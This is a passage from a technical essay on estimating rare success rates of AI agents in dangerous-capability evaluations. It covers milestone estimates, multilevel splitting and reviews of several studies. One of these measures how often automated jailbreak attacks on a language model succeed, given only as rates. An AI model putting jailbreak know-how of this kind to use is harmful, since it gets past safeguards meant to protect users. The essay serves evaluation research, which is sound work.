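A small $o$ matters a lot when the product is small. Højmark and colleagues describe a step with 12 possible answers, which an agent could guess correctly one time in 12 after failing everything before it. Suppose an agent passes the first stage one time in 20 and then finds the answer half the time, and guesses whenever it fails the first stage. It succeeds through the milestone 2.5% of the time. Guessing adds 95% × 1/12, or 7.9%, which brings the total to 10.4%. The milestone estimate is too low by a factor of four because it omits guessing, which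 accounts for most of the agent's successes. Whether a lucky guess should count as success depends on the purpose of the evaluation, but a dangerous outcome is just as dangerous when the agent reaches it by luck.

Reordering causes the same loss. A program with three unrelated bugs has six possible orders of repair. If the agent is equally likely to use any of them and the evaluator accepts only one, the milestone estimate covers a sixth of the successes. Milestones based on the number of repairs help, because every successful attempt passes through "at least one bug fixed" and then "at least two bugs fixed", whatever order it uses. But each of these milestones covers several different states. After the first repair, any one of the three bugs may be gone, so the evaluator has to start later attempts from the right mixture of these states.

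Such a redefinition doesn't help with a route that nobody has thought of. The evaluator could find such a route by checking whether any successful attempts skipped a milestone, but a milestone estimate is most useful when there are few successes or none. An easier version of the task would supply some successes, although the agent may solve it differently.

### Prepared states and reached states

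A milestone is usually a whole family of states. Many different scripts count as repaired, and some are easier to use than others. Let $v(x)$ be the chance of passing the next stage from state $x$, and let $\mu(x)$ be the probability that an attempt that reaches the milestone does so in state $x$. The rate that the chain rule requires is the average

$$\sum_x \mu(x)\,v(x)$$

An evaluator who starts from prepared states replaces $\mu$ with different weights, often putting all the weight on one state.

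Suppose half of the agent's repaired scripts are clean and lead to success 9% of the time, and the other half are messy and lead to success 1% of the time. The average is 5%, the one in 20 of the running example. A human-written repair will probably be clean, and starting every second-stage attempt from a clean script raises the milestone estimate from 0.25% to 0.45%. A human-written repair can also make the estimate too low. An agent that repaired the script itself has a record of what it changed and why, but an agent that starts from someone else's repair has to work this out. If that lowers its success rate to one in 40, the estimate is half the true rate. Højmark and colleagues found errors in both directions when they used human-written solutions.

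The bias disappears if every state that counts as the milestone offers the same chance of success, whichever way the attempt got there. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, make an assumption of this kind and call it the milestone Markov property. Once an attempt has reached the milestone state $s_i$, its earlier stages give no further information about the later ones:

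$$P(\text{later stages}\mid s_i,\ \text{earlier stages})\approx P(\text{later stages}\mid s_i)$$

If the state includes only that the agent has picked up the right object, a prepared state is the same as a reached one, but the assumption is strong. The assumption is much safer if the state includes the complete contents of the agent's files and transcript, but then a human-written solution is a different state from any the agent would have reached, and the equation doesn't connect the two.

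Wang and colleagues use milestones to train agents, not to estimate success rates. They expect the property to be only approximate when an agent carries limited resources from one stage to the next or must finish within a time limit. One of their results suggests that it can fail badly. Their training method rewards an agent partly for reaching each milestone and partly for how the whole attempt turns out. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the success rate was 91.4% with both parts of the reward and 23.4% without the second. They attribute the drop to training on milestones alone, which can reinforce actions that reach a milestone but lead to failure later. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the success rate fell only from 75.6% to 67.9%. These are single training runs and other explanations are possible, but the ALFWorld result is what one would expect if some ways of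 reaching a milestone leave the agent much worse off than others.

Using these rates to put an upper limit on a real-world risk requires another assumption, which Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption. It holds that the success rates measured from prepared states are at least as high as those from any state the agent reaches in use. More attempts from the same prepared states cannot test this. An evaluator can test part of it by comparing prepared states with reached ones at the early milestones, which the agent sometimes reaches by itself. At the late milestones, where prepared states are most needed, there may be no reached states to compare them with.

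### Weighing bias against variance

A biased estimate can still be closer to the truth than an unbiased one. Suppose the true success rate is one in 400 and the milestone estimate converges to one in 800, perhaps because a prepared state halves the success rate of the second stage. Its bias is −1/800. If we ignore its own variance, its mean squared error is 1/640,000. The mean squared error of the plain count is $p(1-p)/N$, which falls to the same level at

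$$N=\frac{1-p}{p\,b^2}=\frac{399}{0.25}=1{,}596$$

Here $b$, the bias as a fraction of the true rate, is one half. With fewer than about 1,600 complete attempts, the estimate that is wrong by a factor of two has the lower mean squared error.

For a bias of $b$, the break-even point is about $1/b^2$ expected successes. This is 4 successes for a bias of 50%, 25 for 20%, and 100 for 10%.

In practice the milestone estimate has variance too. The next table includes this variance for an evaluator whose prepared state lowers the second-stage rate from one in 20 to one in 40. Each row compares the milestone estimate with as many complete attempts as the same number of stage attempts would allow, assuming that failed attempts stop early and all stage attempts use the same resources.

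| Attempts per stage | Complete attempts at equal cost | Mean squared error of the milestone estimate, in millionths | Mean squared error of the plain count, in millionths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 190 | 2.6 | 13.1 |
| 300 | 571 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 1,905 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

The milestone estimate is far better than the plain count on a small budget but worse on a large one. Its error cannot fall below 1.6 millionths, the square of its bias, while the plain count's error keeps falling as the budget grows. The evaluator doesn't know the size of the bias, and so doesn't know at what budget the plain count becomes better.

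Mean squared error is also a questionable measure here because it penalizes low estimates of a small probability $p$ only lightly. An estimate can fall below $p$ by at most $p$ but can exceed it by much more. This is why an evaluator who always reports zero scores so well.

When the event is dangerous, underestimating its probability usually causes a larger loss than overestimating it. Suppose a developer can pay $C$ for a safeguard that completely prevents a harm of size $L$. The safeguard is worth buying if the expected harm $pL$ is greater than $C$. If the estimate of $p$ is too high by a factor $f$, the developer sometimes buys a safeguard that isn't worth buying and loses $C-pL$, which is always less than $C$. If the estimate is too low by the same factor, the developer goes without the safeguard whenever $pL$ is below $fC$, and the loss can be almost $(f-1)C$. When $f=10$, the loss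 can approach $0.9C$ for the overestimate and $9C$ for the underestimate.

The plain count is also often too low, since it is usually zero. But the evaluator can see how little data it rests on, and after 100 failures the rule of three still gives an upper bound of 3% on the success rate. A milestone estimate can be too low without its confidence interval showing it. With 500 attempts at each stage, a typical 95% interval around one in 800 excludes the true value of one in 400, and more attempts only narrow the interval. Bypassed milestones always lower the estimate, and so do shared causes when the evaluator restarts without them. An evaluator of dangerous tasks therefore has more reason to worry about an estimate that is too low than about one that is too high.

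### Probabilities that people judge instead of counting

People also multiply stage probabilities when they have no attempts to count. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, named the characteristic error of such estimates the multiple stage fallacy. A forecaster lists several things that must all happen, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies the probabilities to get a tiny number. Listing enough stages can make almost anything look improbable, including things that later happen.

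His main example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the stages as the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%, and Silver published a figure of 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

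That one outcome doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because events with a probability of 2% do happen. The entry focuses on the last two stages. By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four, and by Silver's numbers his chance of passing the remaining two was 25%. Prediction markets put it at 75%, or roughly 80% for winning enough delegates and 90% for surviving the convention. This is better evidence, though still not conclusive, because Silver's 50% for each stage should have been an average over all the ways Trump might have passed the first four, while the market prices reflected the way he actually did, with months of extra news.

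Yudkowsky identifies three problems. The first two, which are familiar from agent evaluations, are that forecasters multiply unconditional probabilities where they need conditional ones and that they overlook other routes to the outcome. The third is a bias in human judgment. People prefer probabilities near the middle of the scale, so every stage they add lowers the product. He also thinks that forecasters who know to use conditional probabilities will still adjust them too little, since imagining that Trump has won four stages changes their beliefs much less than watching him do it.

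Silver's wording fits this last point, since he did phrase the late obstacle as a conditional. Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) quotes him as arguing that if Trump "made it this far", the party would go to great lengths to stop him. But a party able to stop Trump at the end would probably have stopped him earlier, so if he had passed four stages, the party was more likely to be one that couldn't stop him. The table of five steps above shows how large this effect can be. If Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate with a 90% chance at every stage or a weak one with a 10% chance at each, his overall chance at any single stage was 50%, as in Silver's forecast, but his chance of passing all six was 27%.

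Silver later agreed that the number was too low. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, quotes his view that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. Raising all six stage probabilities from 50% to about 70% is enough to get there. The original odds also didn't come from a statistical model. In a passage that appears in Hot Air's *Nate Silver ponders how he got Trump so wrong* (2016), Silver calls them "subjective odds", or educated guesses.

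Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should estimate probabilities this way. The best reply comes from the blogger Jeff Kaufman. Yudkowsky had used Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work (that someone could revive a person frozen after death) as an especially bad example. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016), Kaufman points out that all his probabilities were conditional on nothing earlier having gone wrong. He had also looked for other routes, and he thought the most plausible one, physical revival instead of a computer simulation of the brain, had a chance of less than 0.1%. He wanted cryonics to work, so he was not looking for extra stages to add, and he had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up.

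He concedes that it is hard to imagine the earlier stages going well and then take that fully into account, which he says is a reason to trust such estimates less. The middle-of-the-scale problem also affected him. In his first version, the categories for "other" reasons added up to a 75% chance of failure. But he argues that guessing at a large, uncertain event in one go is worse, because there is very little to base the guess on. Breaking the event into steps makes people think about each one and helps them avoid excessive optimism about plans.

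This seems right but incomplete. The chain rule holds for judged probabilities as well as counted ones, and Yudkowsky objects to the numbers people put into it. Forecasters can check some of those numbers. Splitting a stage in two should leave the overall probability unchanged, so a stage with a 50% chance should become two equally likely stages with about a 71% chance each. A forecaster who gives 50% to the whole stage and to each half has made a mistake, and can find it before the outcome is known.

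Kaufman's evidence that decomposition works in practice is the conversion funnel, in which a business estimates what share of visitors will complete each step towards a purchase and multiplies the shares. He reports that such estimates do "pretty well", though he gives no figures. But a business with a working website can count how many visitors complete each step and correct a bad guess within days. Silver had no earlier Trump campaigns to learn from, and estimates for cryonics can't be checked against past revivals because there have been none.

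## Simulation: restarting from states the process has reached

Prepared states cause bias because they may differ from the states that a process reaches by itself. A computer simulation doesn't need prepared states. Its complete state is in memory, so splitting can save the state when a run reaches a milestone and continue from an exact copy. Simulation also lets us check milestone estimates against the true success rate, which we can calculate for some simple processes.

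### How splitting works

Splitting requires a progress measure, which is a number calculated from the current state that should rise as the process gets closer to success. The user picks several increasing values of this number, called levels, and each level serves as a milestone. One common version works like this:

1. Start $N$ copies of the process from the beginning and run each one until it reaches the first level or fails.
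2. Save the state of every copy that reached the level, and record what fraction did.
3. Pick $N$ starting states at random from the saved ones, allowing repeats, and run a new copy from each until it reaches the next level or fails.
4. Continue up to the last level, which is success, and multiply the fractions.

If no copy reaches some level, the estimate is zero. Hodgson, Johansen and Pollock (2021), in *Unbiased Simulation of Rare Events in Continuous Time*, call this method fixed-effort splitting. In the older version, every copy that reaches a level splits into a fixed number of new copies. That number is hard to choose, because the population dies out if the number is too small and grows out of control if it is too large.

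Kahn and Harris used splitting in 1951 to estimate how often particles get through a nuclear shield, and credited the idea to John von Neumann. According to *Multistability and rare spontaneous transitions in barotropic $\beta$-plane turbulence* (2020), splitting originated in the Manhattan Project and was then largely forgotten until the 1990s, when chemists and network engineers began using it. In 1999 Glasserman and colleagues analyzed splitting with several levels, including how many copies to make at each. For example, if one copy in five gets from a level to the next, each copy that arrives should be split into about five.

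Au and Beck's subset simulation (2001) extended the method to problems with no process to restart. For example, an engineer may want to know how often a building fails when its loads and materials vary at random. Each sample is a list of random inputs, and the program makes new samples by slightly changing the inputs of an old one. It keeps a change only if the building's response still exceeds the current level. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which explores a probability distribution through many small random changes. Subset simulation also sets the levels as it runs, usually so that the top tenth of the samples pass each one.

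Cérou and Guyader (2007) applied adaptive levels to processes that unfold in time. Their method, adaptive multilevel splitting, runs every copy until it ends and records the highest level each one reached. It then discards the copies with the lowest maximum and replaces each with a branch of a better copy, starting from the point where the better copy first reached the discarded copy's maximum. It repeats this until every copy has succeeded. The user no longer has to guess good levels in advance, but still has to supply the progress measure.

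### A walk with a known answer

Consider a walk that starts at position 1 and moves up one step with probability 1/3 or down one step with probability 2/3. It succeeds if it reaches 20 before it reaches 0. From position $x$, the probability of reaching a higher position $b$ before 0 is

$$\frac{2^x-1}{2^b-1}$$

so the true success rate is $1/(2^{20}-1)$, or about one in 1,048,575.

With levels at 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20, the first stage has a success rate of 1/3, the second 1/5, and the remaining eight between 24% and 25%. With 1,000 copies per stage, splitting takes about 191,000 steps in total. A complete attempt from position 1 takes three steps on average, because most walks fall to zero almost at once. The same number of steps would therefore allow about 63,600 complete attempts.

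| | Counting complete attempts | Splitting with ten levels |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of steps | 191,000 | 191,000 |
| Chance that the estimate is zero | 94% | practically none |
| Relative error | 406% | 17.5% |

If the count finds a success, its estimate is at least 16 times the true rate. The count would need about 103 million steps, roughly 540 times as many, to match the relative error of splitting.

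The advantage is this large because failures are quick. Suppose instead that the walk is equally likely to go up or down and must get from 1 to 400 before reaching 0. Its success rate is one in 400, and a level at 20 divides it into two stages with success rates of one in 20, as in the running example. But a copy takes 19 steps on average at the first stage and 7,600 at the second, because a walk that has reached 20 takes a long time to fall back to 0. With 100 copies per stage, splitting has a relative variance of 0.416, while complete attempts with the same total number of steps have about half that, 0.209.

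Under the allocation rule from the section on variance, we would run 20 copies at the first stage for every copy at the second. Complete attempts already produce that ratio, so splitting doesn't improve on them. To first order, this is true wherever we put the levels. Rarity alone therefore doesn't guarantee that splitting will help.

### Shared ancestors do not cause bias

After a few levels, many copies have the same ancestor, so their results are not independent, but this does not bias the estimate.

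Take two stages. Let $R_j$ be 1 if the $j$-th of the $N$ initial copies reaches the milestone and 0 if it doesn't, and let $v(x_j)$ be the chance of success from the state where it arrives. Suppose $N_1$ copies arrive. A new copy starts from one of the $N_1$ saved states, chosen at random, so it succeeds with a probability equal to the average of $v$ over those states. Given the results of the first stage, the estimate is therefore on average

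$$\frac{N_1}{N}\times\frac{1}{N_1}\sum_{j=1}^{N}R_j\,v(x_j)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}R_j\,v(x_j)$$

The number of arrivals cancels. Each term on the right is the chance that an initial copy reaches the milestone and then succeeds. This averages to $p$, so the whole sum does too. Copies with a shared ancestor tend to succeed or fail together, but this correlation doesn't change the average of the sum. For more levels, the same argument works backwards from the last one. Hodgson and colleagues credit the rigorous proof to Amrein and Künsch (2011), who also corrected an error in an earlier argument.

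The proof depends on choosing the saved states at random. If an evaluator restarts only from the states that look most promising, $v$ is averaged over the wrong states, and the estimate will probably be too high. Throwing away runs that died out and trying again also makes the estimate too high, because those runs should count as zeros in the average.

Adaptive levels need a further proof, because the same copies determine both where the level is and what fraction passes it. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, show that adaptive multilevel splitting is unbiased for any progress measure and any number of copies, provided it handles ties correctly. Suppose three of ten copies share the lowest maximum. Only seven copies got past that level, so the correct fraction is 7/10. A program that removes only one of the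 three and multiplies by 9/10 wrongly counts the other two as having passed.

### Few ancestors make the estimate noisier

Shared ancestors do increase the variance. In the running example, 100 first-stage attempts produce only about five repaired scripts, and all 100 second-stage attempts start from those five. The formula for independent stages gives a relative error of 65%. That is correct if every repaired script offers the same chance of success. If the scripts differ, the relative variance increases by approximately

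$$\frac{\text{variance of } v(x) \text{ among reached states}}{(\text{mean of } v(x))^2}\times\frac{1}{Np_1}$$

where $Np_1$ is the expected number of saved states, here five. This is the separate term that Lagnoux and Lezaud found. The table shows its effect for three kinds of repaired script, all with an average success rate of 5%.

| Success rate from a repaired script | Relative error with 100 second-stage attempts | Relative error with unlimited second-stage attempts |
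|---|---|---|
| 5% from every script | 65% | 44% |
| 9% from half of them, 1% from the other half | 74% | 56% |
| 50% from one in ten, 0% from the rest | 148% | 141% |

In the last row, 61% of evaluations save no usable script at the first stage and are certain to give an estimate of zero.

The evaluator can easily miss this problem. If one of the five saved scripts is usable, about ten of the 100 second-stage attempts will succeed, and a standard error calculated from those ten successes looks acceptably small. But it leaves out the variation due to which scripts happened to be saved. The evaluator can measure the uncertainty better by repeating the whole procedure from the beginning several times and seeing how much the final estimates differ. The downward walk didn't have this problem because every copy that reaches a level is at the same position, whichever ancestor it came from.

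Subset simulation has the same weakness. Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, warn that its samples are dependent and that too few of them per level can make the estimate very inaccurate. Their toy example has two random inputs and fails when

$$x_2+0.7\,(x_1-0.1)^2\ge 5$$

In most failures, $x_1$ is far above or far below zero. If all the samples that survive an early level lie on one side, small changes may never move any of them to the other side, and the estimate then leaves out the failures there.

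### Choosing the progress measure

A bad progress measure fills the simulation with copies that look advanced but have little chance of success. Suppose a robot has to leave a maze, and we measure progress by its straight-line distance from the exit. Half the attempts enter a dead end that runs up to the exit wall. Another 1% find the real route, and the rest fail early. Copies in the dead end pass the next two levels every time but never get out. Copies on the real route pass each of those levels half the time and then always leave the maze, so the true success rate is 1% × 1/2 × 1/2, or one in 400.

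| Stage | Fraction that passes | Share of passing copies on the real route |
|---|---|---|
| To level 1 | 51% | 2.0% |
| To level 2 | 99% | 1.0% |
| To level 3 | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| To the exit | 0.5% | 100% |

The first three stages remove the useful copies and keep the useless ones, even though these stages look easy. With 100 copies per stage, an average of only 0.5 copies are still on the real route at level 3, so the estimate is usually zero. Splitting with this measure is therefore worse than not splitting: its relative variance is about 6, compared with 2.5 for complete attempts using the same total number of stage attempts.

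The estimate is still unbiased, but only because a rare, very high result balances the many that are too low. Ten runs will probably include none of the high ones. Bréhier and colleagues call this "apparent bias". In some of their experiments, the confidence intervals from different progress measures didn't overlap until they had done enough runs. They use this as a check. Since the estimate is unbiased for any measure, a clear disagreement between two measures means that at least one needs more runs. Agreement is weaker evidence that there are enough runs, because both measures could give high scores to the same dead end.

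The ideal progress measure is the chance of success from the current state. All copies at a level would then have the same chance of success, and the extra variance from shared ancestors would disappear. But calculating that chance would already solve the estimation problem, so in practice people use a measure they hope will rise and fall with it.

### Rare outputs of language models

Three papers from 2026 apply these methods to language models. They differ a lot in how well they could check their answers.

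Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate how often a model's top choice for the next token is one particular token when the input is random. They tested tiny models, with one, two or four layers, on eight input distributions and 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton had already measured these probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random inputs, so Parulekar and Liu could compare their estimates with brute-force results.

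Their version of adaptive splitting searches over the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it calculates each token's score, rather than over text. The progress measure is the gap between the target token's score and the highest score of any other token, and the event happens when the gap reaches zero. To make new samples, the program changes the activations slightly, guided by a probability distribution that Parulekar and Liu fitted to activations from ordinary inputs.

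Methods that searched for suitable inputs often found none for the rarest tokens and returned zero. The strongest earlier method, which recombines parts of different activations as if they were independent, avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Splitting came closer to the true values on average, though its errors varied more from token to token. Under a loss that weights errors in both directions about equally, splitting beat the earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. Under a loss that penalizes underestimates heavily, the earlier method did better because its estimates were too high.

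The brute-force answer is noisy for the rarest tokens. For a token with probability one in a billion, 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four hits, which gives a relative error of 48%. The estimators' errors are much larger. Some of the splitting estimates were far too low, which Parulekar and Liu attribute mainly to a fitted distribution that did not match the real activations in the tails. Splitting is unbiased only for the distribution it samples from, so a poor fit can bias the result in the same way as a poor choice of prepared state.

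*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses subset simulation on full responses. It looks for responses of at least 20,000 tokens and for responses that consist almost entirely of repetition. Each prompt comes from a random list of 200 numbers, which a small language model turns into 40 tokens. The prompts are therefore mostly not sentences that anyone would write, and the paper does not present the results as rates in normal use. Switching to another small model changed one estimate by a factor of about 56.

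The subset simulation starts with 200 prompts and stops if at least 20 produce the behavior. Otherwise it extends the sample to 1,000. At each further level, it keeps the 100 most severe prompts and generates 900 new ones from them. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, at its high reasoning setting, 3,700 responses gave an estimated probability of about one in 3,000 that a response reaches 20,000 tokens. At that rate, plain sampling of 3,700 responses would produce only one or two successes on average. If all the samples were independent, the relative error of the subset simulation would be about 17%, but the new prompts at each level descend from only 100 others, so the real error is larger.

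Eshra and colleagues compared four of their 42 evaluations with direct counts, using five independent runs for each. All four averages fell within the direct count's 95% interval. This supports the method for probabilities large enough to measure by direct counting, but they make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer events. They also don't correct for ties, which are likely when many responses have the same length.

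*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measures progress by running each sample through a neural network and calculating how close the result is to those of known failures, rather than using a measure designed by hand. The first test estimates how often small random changes to an image make a classifier of handwritten digits get the digit wrong. A direct count from a million changes per image gave an average failure rate of 0.403% over 100 images. The paper's five best measures all gave averages between 0.402% and 0.403%, while a conventional version of subset simulation gave 0.964%, or 2.4 times the true rate.

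This is a good check against a known answer, although a rate of one in 250 isn't very rare. The learned measures also used about 50% to 60% more samples than the conventional version. Wang, Dong and colleagues attribute the conventional version's error to its threshold, which counted many harmless changes as failures. More samples would not fix that, because the program would still be measuring the wrong event.

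Their second test concerns jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. They collected 40,320 records of automated attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a second model judged which ones had worked. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time. To make success rare, they multiplied this rate by an assumed share of users who are attackers, such as one in 1,000. Estimates from the best progress measure were within 2.6% of the reference value on average, while those from a measure that had done well on the digits were off by 56.6%.

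The choice of measure clearly matters, but the 2.6% means less than it seems to. The reference value comes from a limited sample and is uncertain by about 28% either way. Success was also not rare among attacks, since the rarity comes from the assumed share of attackers. The method also multiplies its result by a correction factor calculated from labeled attacks of the same kind. Without a new factor for a second kind of attack, its error was about 42% instead of 2.93%. An evaluator with enough labeled attacks to calculate that factor could probably estimate the success rate by counting the successes among them.

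### What changes with long tasks

In all three papers, a single output determines whether the event has happened. To get a new sample similar to an old one, the program changes the input or the activations and computes a complete new result, so it never has to pause a task and resume it later.

When an agent works for hours, much of the randomness comes from the attempt itself. To use splitting, an evaluator must save everything that could affect the rest of the attempt. The agent's transcript and files are easy to copy. Running programs are harder to copy, and the evaluator cannot rewind an outside website or unsend the agent's emails. If the saved state is incomplete, the restarted copy is in a different state from the one the agent reached, and the proof that the estimate is unbiased no longer applies.

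Restarted copies also need fresh randomness. Eshra and colleagues had most of their models always choose the most likely token, which worked because the randomness came from the prompts. If an agent did this in an environment that always responds the same way, 100 copies of one saved state would produce 100 identical attempts.

Agent attempts are also expensive, so evaluators may have only a few saved states at a late milestone, which is when shared ancestors add the most variance. Parulekar and Liu do not cover events that unfold over many steps, which they leave to future work.

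## Experiments on AI agents: milestone estimates against measured success

We can calculate the true success rate of a simple random walk but not of an AI agent, so in 2024 Højmark and colleagues compared milestone estimates with success rates measured by counting successful attempts. The estimates were close to the measured rates when an attempt had to pass every milestone in order. When success depended only on the final answer, the estimates were too low, in one case by half and in another by much more.

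### How the method entered AI evaluation

Phuong and colleagues, who had introduced the method earlier that year, tested Google's Gemini models. They first had the agent attempt the whole task. If no attempt succeeded, they turned to milestones, and if the agent could not pass a milestone, they measured how much help it needed from a human expert. According to Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, Phuong's team ran the agent ten times from a prepared state at the start of each stage and reported an upper limit on the success rate of the whole task.

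They calculated this limit with Bayesian statistics, which combines the data with a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible before any data arrive. Their prior treated every stage success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $s$ successes in $n$ attempts, the average estimate for the stage is then

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

which is the adjustment with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure described earlier, so the milestone estimate is never zero. The upper limit is the value that the product of the stage success rates falls below with a probability of 97.5%, given the prior and the data.

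### Ten tasks, graded in two ways

Højmark and colleagues kept this calculation but made 100 attempts per stage and started the later stages from states where the earlier milestones had been reached. Their ten tasks had two to eight milestones each and involved running code, using a terminal, and solving logic and math problems. Several were adapted from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose AI assistants. They chose tasks in which each step depends on the result of the one before, which favors the milestone method. GPT-4o attempted six of the tasks, and the weaker GPT-3.5 attempted the other four.

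They also ran 100 complete attempts at each task, using the same prompt as in the stage attempts, which told the agent to submit an answer at every milestone. They graded these attempts in two ways. Under strict grading, an attempt succeeded only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone, in the right order, and at the end. Under final-answer grading, only the last submission counted.

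| Task | Milestones | Milestone estimate | Upper limit (97.5%) | Measured, strict grading | Measured, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% |
| Freon volume | 2 | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% |
| Food sales | 2 | 76.9% | 84.4% | 73% | 95% |
| Secret Santa | 3 | 31.7% | 39.8% | 38% | 48% |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 66.6% | 75.3% | 72% | 76% |
| Marathon pace | 2 | 17.6% | 23.2% | 20% | 25% |
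| Fibonacci square | 3 | 24.8% | 32.8% | 27% | 29% |
| Debugging program | 2 | 36.4% | 45.2% | 30% | 40% |
| Agent script | 2 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| Double then double | 8 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% | 96% |

Under strict grading, the measured rate was outside the interval for only one task, agent script, in which the agent edits a program, runs it, and edits it again based on the output. On average, the estimates were 1.7 percentage points too low. Eight of the ten were too low and two were too high, a split that could easily be due to chance.

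Under final-answer grading, all ten estimates were too low, by an average of 13.8 points, and seven of the measured rates were above the upper limit. The largest gap was in the scavenger hunt, in which the agent solves puzzles in text files to find the next file. The milestone estimate was 39%, but the agent succeeded 79% of the time.

### Where the missing successes went

Both measured rates come from the same attempts, so the difference between them is the share of attempts that reached the right final answer without a full set of correct milestone submissions. There were 33 such attempts out of 100 in the scavenger hunt and 33 in freon volume, a set of calculations about a refrigerant. Over all ten tasks, 582 attempts had a correct final answer, and 121 of these, or about one in five, lacked a full set of correct milestone submissions.

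These 121 attempts account for 12.1 points of the average gap of 13.8. The other 1.7 points were already present under strict grading. Almost all of the underestimation therefore comes from successes that bypass the milestones, the quantity $o$ in the section on bias, and very little from errors in the stage success rates.

Højmark and colleagues give the same explanation. They point to lucky guesses and to steps done in a different order. In one of Phuong and colleagues' tasks, for example, the agent can install software before signing up for an online service, although the milestones list these in the opposite order. An agent can also use an unexpected method. One math problem had a milestone in kilometers per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour.

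Sometimes the agent passes a milestone but gets no credit because it forgot to submit or used the wrong syntax. An evaluator can fix this without changing the milestones, for example by checking the agent's files instead of waiting for a submission. The published results don't separate these errors from cases where the agent really took another route, so we don't know how much of the bias better grading would remove.

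They expect the method to work for a narrow class of tasks with only one sensible route. Their example is setting up a Bitcoin wallet, where the agent has to download the software, create the wallet and generate an address, in that order.

### How strong the evidence is

The count of seven misses out of ten overstates the disagreement because it treats the measured rate as exact. A rate from 100 attempts has its own standard error, which is about 4.3 points for both collatz sequence and marathon pace. The measured rate was above the upper limit by only 0.7 points for collatz sequence and 1.8 points for marathon pace. Allowing for the uncertainty in both the estimate and the measurement, the gap between them is about 1.5 standard errors in each task, which isn't enough to show a bias in either.

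The gaps in the scavenger hunt, freon volume and food sales are all more than four standard errors, and the gap in Secret Santa is about 2.5. Agent script had too few successes for this kind of calculation, but if its true rate were at the upper limit of 0.3%, three or more successes in 100 attempts would occur only about 0.35% of the time. So there is good evidence of underestimation in five tasks.

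The single miss under strict grading is much weaker evidence because it depends on one success in 100 attempts. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 0.03% to 5.4%, which includes the milestone estimate. If the true rate were 0.3%, 100 attempts would produce at least one success 26% of the time.

The milestone estimate for this task also has less behind it than the table suggests. Seven of the 100 first-stage attempts passed. With the formula above, and no successes at all in the second stage, the estimate is

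$$\frac{8}{102}\times\frac{1}{102}=0.08\%$$

which rounds to the published 0.1%. One second-stage success would have given 0.15%, which rounds to 0.2%. So it seems that none of the 100 second-stage attempts succeeded, and that the estimate is above zero only because of the prior.

A larger limitation is that success was common in nine of the ten tasks, with strict rates from 20% to 96%. At such rates an evaluator can count complete attempts and has little need for milestones. The experiment shows that bypassed milestones can cause a large bias, but only the agent script task provides evidence about rare success. In that task the final-answer rate was 30 times the rounded estimate, but because there were only three successes, the true factor could be from about 6 to 85.

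Testing the method where success is rare would take many more complete attempts than the 1,000 in this experiment, which were spread over ten tasks. Suppose a task's true success rate is one in 400 and the milestone estimate is half that. For the difference to equal two standard errors, the relative standard error of the plain count must be 25%, which requires about 16 successes, or 6,400 complete attempts at that one task.

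### Replacing reached states with a human-written one

Højmark and colleagues examined the agent script result and thought all seven saved first-stage solutions were poor. They reran the second stage with the same model and task, but started from a human-written solution, and the milestone estimate rose from 0.1% to 4.3%. If the first-stage estimate stayed at 8/102, the second-stage success rate was about 55%, compared with no successes in 100 attempts from the agent's own solutions.

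They took the 4.3% as an overestimate because the measured strict rate was 1%. The data don't quite establish this, since a true rate of 4.3% would still produce at most one success in 100 attempts about 7% of the time. The final-answer rate of 3% is closer to 4.3% than to 0.1%, but this could be a coincidence, because final-answer grading also counts successes that skip the milestone.

They explained the low estimate from reached states by saying that poor first-stage solutions had biased the second stage. But if this agent usually produces poor solutions, the chain rule requires starting the second stage from them. The more likely problem is that there were only seven. Suppose one in seven of the agent's first-stage solutions is good enough to finish from and the rest are useless. Then an evaluator who saves seven has a 34% chance of saving no good one, in which case all 100 restarts will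 fail. This is the shared-ancestor problem again, and it makes the interval too narrow.

A human-written solution removes this noise but adds the bias of starting from a prepared state. Complete successes are too rare for their count to show which error is larger.

### Measuring how much expert help an agent needs

A prepared state doesn't help if the agent never gets through the next stage either. For such cases Phuong and colleagues used a method called expert best-of-N. At each step the model writes $N$ possible next messages, and a program sorts them by how probable the model considers them. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first one that makes progress. The further down the list the expert has to go, the more help the agent is counted as having received. Picking message number $i$ costs $\log_2(i(i+1))$ bits of help, and converting the bits into a probability multiplies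 the estimated success rate by

$$\frac{1}{i(i+1)}$$

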